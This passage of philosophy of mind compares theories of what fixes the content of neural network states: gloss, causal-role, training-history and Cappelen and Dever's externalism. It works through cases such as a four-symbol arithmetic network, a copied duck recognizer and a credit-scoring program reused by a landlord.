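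Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the theory of content that would give us, as interpreters, the most knowledge. Which theory that is can depend on how many speculators apply for loans and on whether the bank lends to speculators at all. This is a sensible way to choose a useful interpretation, but it makes the choice depend on our interests again. Content that depends on facts outside the network can still depend on what we want from the network.

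Cappelen and Dever also consider doing without content. On this view, when a program trained on photographs of stop signs lights up, we treat the light as evidence of a stop sign. They object that we don't know what the program responds to. It may be a complicated property that happened to go with stop signs in the training photographs. Tiny changes to a picture can make the program respond wrongly, as they do with other image classifiers, which suggests that one can occur without the other. If we say only that the program tracks that property, its response to an altered picture is no longer a misclassification. To call it a misclassification, we have to claim that the program is a stop sign detector, and we can't establish that from the weights alone.

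### How objective each view makes content

The network with four symbols shows how these views differ. Suppose a programmer trained it on examples of multiplication, and an engineer now uses it to add quarter turns.

| View | What makes a description of content right | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Gloss | Our explanatory aims, within limits set by causes | Multiplies or adds turns, depending on what we are explaining |
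| Causal role | The roles of inner states, given what the inputs and outputs mean | Whichever operation fits the meaning of the symbols |
| Training history | The successes that training preserved | Multiplies, if those successes were correct products |
| Externalism of Cappelen and Dever | The labels and the program's other links with people, read so as to give us the most knowledge | Probably multiplies, but the new use might change this |

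None of these views makes content arbitrary. Someone who treats content as a gloss can still reject the digit-by-digit comparison, because no labeling fits it, and accept that swapping activations would favor "mine" over "black" in Othello. But none of the views can derive a unique content from the network's internals alone. The causal-role view comes closest, but it requires the inputs and outputs to have meanings already.

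The training-history view makes content the most independent of present interests, since nobody can change what training rewarded. But its answer may not help the engineer, and the answer is unclear if the two ways of producing the examples led to the same file. Copied networks are another difficult case. Cappelen and Dever imagine a duck-recognizing network that someone trains in Oslo and emails to a computer in Austin. The copy has had no training of its own, but unlike Swampman, it has its weights because the original's training succeeded. It therefore seems reasonable to let the copy inherit the original's content, which requires counting the history of the weights as well as the history of the machine.

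The views also differ on what counts as an error when a network is put to a new use. Suppose a landlord buys SmartCredit and uses its scores to predict which tenants will damage a flat. The program rates one applicant as high risk, and this applicant would repay any loan but would ruin the carpets. On the training-history view the score is wrong, because the program's past successes concerned loans. Egan can say that it is wrong about loans and right about flats, and that the landlord cares only about flats. A study of causal roles inside the program doesn't settle whether the score is wrong, since nothing inside it has changed. Cappelen and Dever would have to ask whether the landlord learns more by reading the scores as claims about damage. If the landlord then retrains the program on reports of damaged flats, the training-history view will eventually count the same score as correct, but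 it doesn't specify how many reports this takes.
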